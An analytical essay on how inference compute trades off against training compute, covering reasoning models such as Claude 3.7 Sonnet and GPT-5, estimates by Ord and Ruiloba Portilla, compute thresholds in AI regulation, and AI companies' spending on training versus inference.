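Ho and Berg's token counts allow a rough estimate of the exchange rate, which they did not calculate themselves. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. With extended thinking, it therefore wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or used 1.3 to 1.8 OOM more inference compute, for a gain worth about 1 OOM of training compute. The 2023 estimate for repeated sampling with hard-to-check answers, 1.45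 OOM, is within this range.

The agreement is partly luck. If the gain in training compute could be anywhere from 1x to 100x, the exchange rate could be as good as 0.65 OOM of inference for each OOM of training, or there could be no tradeoff.

The 2023 curves also use a different baseline, the inference compute of a model trained with more compute. A model with 10 times the training compute would take about 3.2 times as much compute per token to run if the developer followed Chinchilla's ratio. Compared with that larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only about 6 to 19 times as much inference compute, or 0.8 to 1.3 OOM. On this basis, reasoning models did somewhat better than the estimate.

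This average also combines two changes. Only extended thinking resembles the techniques of 2023, because it applies more inference compute to the same model. It took 1 to 1.3 OOM more tokens and was worth about half an OOM of training compute. That is 2 to 2.6 OOM of inference for each OOM of training, or 1.5 to 2.1 after the same correction for model size, which is slightly worse than 1.45. The errors are too large to support an estimate more precise than "somewhat more than 1 OOM".

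Villalobos and Atkinson do not seem to have published a retrospective on their estimates. MIRI observed that they had not been writing explicitly about reasoning models, but others have applied their estimates to these models. Ord's essay for Forethought cites the estimates, along with Jones's work on Hex, and suggests counting each order of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute as 0.7 OOM of training compute, so 1.43 OOM of inference would be worth 1 OOM of training. In the October 2025 version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord instead estimated that 10 times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more training, and that the gains often level off after a few OOM.

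### Longer answers or better training

Ho and Berg credited training with all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet without extended thinking, although the newer model's answers were already two to three times as long. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), used the same data to separate the two effects. He fitted a straight line to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its output tokens, then used the line to predict its score at the shorter length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The difference between that prediction and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from better training, and the rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

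| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The Mock AIME figure is the least certain, because a straight line can't keep fitting as scores approach 0% or 100%. Ord found that an S-shaped curve gave training a larger share there, though still much smaller than inference's. On all three tests, the line extends to shorter answers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave.

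The split also depends on a guess about which model Anthropic started from. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two versions, those account for some of the gain at equal length and reasoning training accounts for even less, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and Ord named testing other companies' models as the obvious next step.

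### Movement along a curve and shifts of the curve

Ord's percentages do not mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have made most of the same gains by writing longer answers. Reasoning training taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, and without it the extra tokens would have helped much less. GPT-4o, for example, couldn't make good use of the extra inference compute when it was given 64 attempts at each AIME problem.

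The 2023 report described tradeoffs between training and inference compute along curves set by the techniques of the time. Reasoning training changed those curves. It added less than 0.1 OOM of training compute and let performance keep rising across about 1.5 OOM of inference compute. A developer could then reach a given score with far less training compute than the old curve required at any level of inference compute.

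In the essay on log-x charts, Forethought distinguishes three ways in which a curve of performance against inference compute can improve: it can shift left, so that every score takes less compute, become steeper, or level off at a higher score. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the shift to the left was small. Its 6-point advantage at equal length on MATH level 5 is equivalent to about a factor of 2 in tokens, and its 4-point advantage on Mock AIME to a factor of less than 1.5. The curve changed most in how far it kept rising. In the terms of Epoch's 2023 estimate, reasoning training widened the span of chain of thought, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson had no estimate, and changed the rate much less.

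Later models shifted the curve to the left, reaching the same scores with fewer tokens. o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on a test of software repair. Ord argued that scaling up reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive. By the 2023 estimates, a 100-fold increase in training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, improves performance as much as about 1,000 times more inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching that step would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

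Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, but doubted the factor of 10,000 behind Ord's calculation. That factor comes from the slopes of a few points on OpenAI's charts, and better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. In one comparison at a smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. The compute needed for a given score also keeps falling. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold.

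### Access to the stronger versions

Reasoning models most directly contradicted the forecast that companies would keep the most capable versions internal or offer them to only a few customers. The public could use o1-preview as soon as it was released, and by February 2025 OpenAI was selling access to its most compute-intensive version at 10 times the price of an ordinary subscription.

The example behind the forecast multiplied the compute for every query by 100. In practice, a provider can use 1,000 times the usual compute on a deep mathematical problem and no extra compute on a simple question, and can charge heavy users more. The multiple was also smaller than 100 for most answers, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 20 to 60.

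The forecast held at the top of the range. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the public model differed from the preview and that customers could not get the preview's level of compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the public model scored 41% and 53% at the low and medium settings, compared with 76% and 88% for the preview. Compute doesn't explain all of this difference, because OpenAI had not trained the public model directly on ARC-AGI puzzles and had tuned it for use as a product.

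### The tasks that improved

The 2023 report predicted that chain of thought would help mainly with tasks that divide into steps. The largest gains did come in mathematics, science and programming, but smaller gains appeared across a much wider range of tasks. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. Scores showed essentially no improvement on only about 10% of the benchmarks, and on most of the others they rose by more than 5 percentage points.

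The exceptions included a test of creative fiction and GeoBench, which asks a model to work out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI had likewise found that people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks. One likely reason is that a computer can mark a mathematical answer during training but can't easily judge a story. Villalobos and Atkinson had considered easy verification only as a way to pick out good answers after the model had written them. In reinforcement learning, the checking happens during training, and the model can then apply what it learned to questions that have no checker.

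The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also beat GPT-4.5, a larger model with a reputation for good writing, on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers. Ease of checking therefore doesn't explain every result. Benchmarks tend to use questions with definite answers, so the share of everyday work that improved may be smaller than 90%.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke OpenAI's pattern of 100-fold increases in training compute between generations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at coding, search and many other tasks.

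Epoch AI's explanation is a tradeoff like those the 2023 report described. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for a model's initial training on text as for the later stages. Improvements in the later stages reduced the initial training needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of 10. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of the initial stage falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the later stages still cost $2 million. This saves about 1 OOM, compared with the 2 OOM that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible on some tasks.

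OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. The figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

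A smaller model also uses less compute per token, which partly offsets the extra compute that long reasoning needs. Companies therefore made their public models cheaper to run, as Villalobos and Atkinson had predicted, but used part of the saving to generate more tokens per answer. Epoch AI could not tell how much the desire for cheaper inference had influenced OpenAI's choice of model size.

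## 2026: new measurements, compute thresholds and spending

### The exchange rate measured on reasoning models

By 2026 there were enough reasoning models to estimate the exchange rate across many of them instead of from one pair. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla did this in August 2026, in a fellowship project at MIRI. The project used test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and training compute figures mostly from Epoch AI's estimates. The four tests were GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

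Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and then by the number of tokens they generated over a whole test. Averaging the ten best scores at each token level gave one curve per band. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla reported this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute for 1 OOM of training compute, almost the same as the 2023 figure of 1.45 for answers that are hard to check. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 OOM. Rounding can't explain the difference, because 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25.

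The gap in inference compute would also be smaller than the gap in tokens, because the less-trained models use less compute per token. At Chinchilla's ratio, they would use about a third as much, so the gap in inference compute would be a factor of about 4.5, or 0.7 OOM. Real models can be closer in size than that. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ by a factor of 9 in training compute, but they use 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters per token, respectively. With that ratio of parameters per token, the gap in inference compute would be about 1 OOM.

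The width of the bands matters even more, because two models from bands that start 1 OOM apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM, so the same data would fit exchange rates from about 0.4 to 2. The best models in one band may also be newer than those in another, and newer models score higher with the same number of tokens. The result is compatible with the 2023 rule but too rough to confirm "somewhat more than 1 OOM" over "somewhat less".

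### Plateaus and differences between tasks

Villalobos and Atkinson had expected the tradeoff to work only over a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla found such a limit on all four tests. Past some number of tokens, the average of the best scores stopped rising or fell, and this happened for models from every half-year period in the data. Newer models generally kept improving up to a higher token count than older ones, except on the long-document test. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

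These plateaus come from comparing different models, not from giving one model more and more tokens. A model that writes a lot may be inefficient, and exam scores must level off as they approach 100%. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, which had the widest span in the 2023 table.

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and each can run at several levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of programming for scientific research, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests, in line with what Snell and colleagues found within one set of maths problems.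 Each model's gain on a test was estimated from only two effort settings, so the factor of five is uncertain.

Ruiloba Portilla considered the shortage of data the main weakness of the analysis. Dividing the public results by training compute, tokens and release date leaves few in each group, and most results come from science, mathematics and other subjects with definite answers. They can be used to estimate the exchange rate at one point in time, but not to tell whether it is changing.

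### Smaller models and repeated sampling

Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to tune their public models for cheap inference, and the trend in model size fits this well. Ruiloba Portilla compared each model's size with the size Chinchilla's formula recommends for its training compute. The ratio of actual to recommended size fell by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months, while the number of training tokens rose further above the recommended number.

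Part of the fall probably also comes from the many recent models that are mixtures of experts. These use only some of their parameters for each token, and the comparison counts only the parameters used. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that use all their parameters for every token, so a mixture of experts looks small by this measure even without overtraining. But ordinary models show plenty of overtraining too. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, nearly 900 per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

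The 2023 report treated overtraining and repeated sampling separately, although it expected techniques with different mechanisms to combine well. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how to use these two together. Their "Train-to-Test" scaling laws choose the number of parameters N, training tokens D and answers per question k within two budgets:

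6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

The second budget is the reason to change how a developer trains the model. If the model has half as many parameters, the same inference budget pays for twice as many attempts. One version of the law adds a term for these attempts to Hoffmann's formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L measures how unlikely the model is to give at least one correct answer in k attempts. With k = C_inf/(2N) in the last term, a larger N reduces the second term but increases the last one, so the best model is smaller than under the Chinchilla ratio and trains on more text. A second version predicts the share of questions solved directly, allowing for differences in question difficulty, and its best model is overtrained even further.

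Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 saved models, including 21 heavily overtrained ones they trained to test the predictions. With equal budgets for training and inference, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% and one with 455 million solved 27.3%. The budget allowed about 27 attempts for the small model and about two for the larger one. Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, though the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat.

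This supports the 2023 expectation that some techniques combine, but only where answers are easy to check, because a question counts as solved if any of the k answers is correct. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on several tasks even the better model solved only a few per cent of the questions. Roberts and colleagues extrapolated the laws to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times larger than their largest.

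### The dispute over training-compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act has a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. All three thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with less compute is less capable.

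Ord argued in the 2025 essay for Forethought that more inference compute could break this link. The essay's rule of thumb is

effective OOM = training OOM + 0.7 × inference OOM

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP were run with 4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, the gain would be equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, for an effective total of 10^26.8 FLOP. Ord rounded this to 10²⁷, which is above all of these thresholds. The extra inference would be too expensive for ordinary use but could be affordable for a few important tasks.

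The rate in this example is close to the 2023 estimate, but Ord applied it well beyond the span of any technique with such a rate. For answers that are hard to check, repeated sampling stopped being efficient after 1.45 OOM of inference. Saving 2.8 OOM of training compute would take a combination of techniques near the top of the 2 to 3 OOM that Villalobos and Atkinson allowed for. Where answers are easy to check, the span of 6 OOM is more than enough for the example, but replacing each OOM of training compute takes 2 OOM of inference compute, so the model would match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP rather than 10²⁷.

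Ruiloba Portilla replied to Ord that scores level off as inference compute increases, so training compute limits what extra inference can achieve. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that compute thresholds remain useful but should leave room for gains from inference.

Ord had acknowledged that many techniques reach plateaus, and that a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times more inference. He and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how long the plateaus will stay where they are. Ord pointed out that companies were quickly learning to use larger multiples, and Ruiloba Portilla's data show newer models making use of more tokens. The correction from tokens to FLOP also supports Ord's argument. If only 0.7 to 1 OOM of inference can replace 1 OOM of training, extra inference is worth more than Ruiloba Portilla's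 figure of 1.4 implies, at least until the plateau.

The reply is most convincing for exam questions answered once. It doesn't cover repeated sampling with an automatic check. Someone might search for security flaws that way, and hacking is one of the capabilities that compute thresholds are supposed to catch.

Ord was also concerned that a developer could give a model extra inference compute to write high-quality training data for a new model of about the same size, and then repeat the process. DeepMind improved its Go program AlphaGo Zero in a similar way, by training the network to predict the results of its own searches. Ruiloba Portilla took this argument more seriously, because cheap inference makes such data cheaper to produce. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's main set of tests at a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging gave 27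 and 32,000. Public data can't show whether companies are running such a loop. MIRI's proposal would separately prohibit later-stage training above 10²³ FLOP.

Compute thresholds also become less effective as training improves. In the essay for Forethought, Ord cited an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level falls by about a factor of 4 a year through better algorithms and hardware. Only the algorithms reduce the FLOP needed, but they let a developer train a more capable model under the same threshold, regardless of how much compute is used for inference. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most closed models, and Ruiloba Portilla warned that the errors are large enough to affect the measured exchange rate between training and inference compute.

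### Cheap verification in 2026

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the widest span, six orders of magnitude of inference compute, for tasks whose answers a computer can check with little compute. They thought that hacking and chip design might be economically important examples, and hacking has become one. A program that exploits a flaw proves that the flaw exists, and failed attempts on a private copy of the software harm nobody. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. There is less evidence on chip design. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, cites a November 2026 news report that Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design, but the news report did not quantify the time saved.

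These cases confirm that the two exceptions were well chosen, at least for software security, but they don't show that the tradeoff extends to 6 orders of magnitude. Measuring that would require knowing the inference compute behind a discovery, the model's training compute, and how a model with less training and more attempts performed on the same search. The data would also need to include unsuccessful searches, which companies have less reason to publicise.

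### Equal spending

Epoch AI's forecast that companies would use similar amounts of compute for training and inference can be compared with OpenAI's spending in 2024, which Epoch AI estimated at $3 billion for training, $2 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference. The research figure assumes that the $1 billion OpenAI reported was half of a cost spread over two years. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They probably leave out the inference Microsoft ran on OpenAI's models for its own products.

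Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training, a reported figure, and $2.7 billion for inference, which it inferred from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. It also collected figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

Final training runs took an estimated 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The last two columns below apply those shares to the R&D figures, although the periods differ slightly for MiniMax and Z.ai.

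| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D to inference | Final training runs | Final runs to inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 to 1 | About $480 million | 1 to 3.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 to 1 | No estimate | No estimate |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 to 1 | About $32 million | 1 to 1.2 |
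| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 to 1 | About $23 million | 2.5 to 1 |

OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on training as on inference if experiments count as training, but almost four times as much on inference as on final training runs alone. Anthropic's spending, 60% on R&D and 40% on inference, appears to support the forecast only if experiments count as training. If its final runs took the same share of R&D as OpenAI's, it spent nearly seven times as much on inference as on those runs.

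The original argument compared one large training run with a year of inference, which is a reason to count only final runs. But the forecast came from minimising the total cost of reaching a given level of performance, so an experiment should also count if it would have been smaller for a smaller final run. Test runs for a particular model meet this condition, while research that will improve many later models mostly doesn't. Synthetic data is harder to classify, because a developer produces it by running one model to train another. None of the accounts separate these uses, so the right ratio probably lies between the two in the table. For OpenAI, that range includes an equal split and stays well within the factor of ten that the forecast allowed. Z.ai's ratio falls outside that factor of ten if all R&D is counted.

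Money is also an imperfect measure of compute. Denain and Wu noted that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so a dollar of research buys fewer FLOP. Timing matters too, because a fast-growing company pays this year to train models that will serve more users next year.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a single figure from the company's share-offering filing, $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Sacra puts the total for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion, and warns that this total covers more than serving customers.

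The combined figure still limits the possible split. If inference had taken 60% of revenue, as Epoch AI inferred for 2025, it would have cost $19.9 billion, more than the whole expense. Inference must therefore have taken a smaller share of revenue than in 2025, unless some of its costs appear elsewhere in the accounts. An equal split would put inference at $9.4 billion, or 28% of revenue. Even an exact split in dollars would not give the split in FLOP, because compute under short-term commitments cost Anthropic significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.
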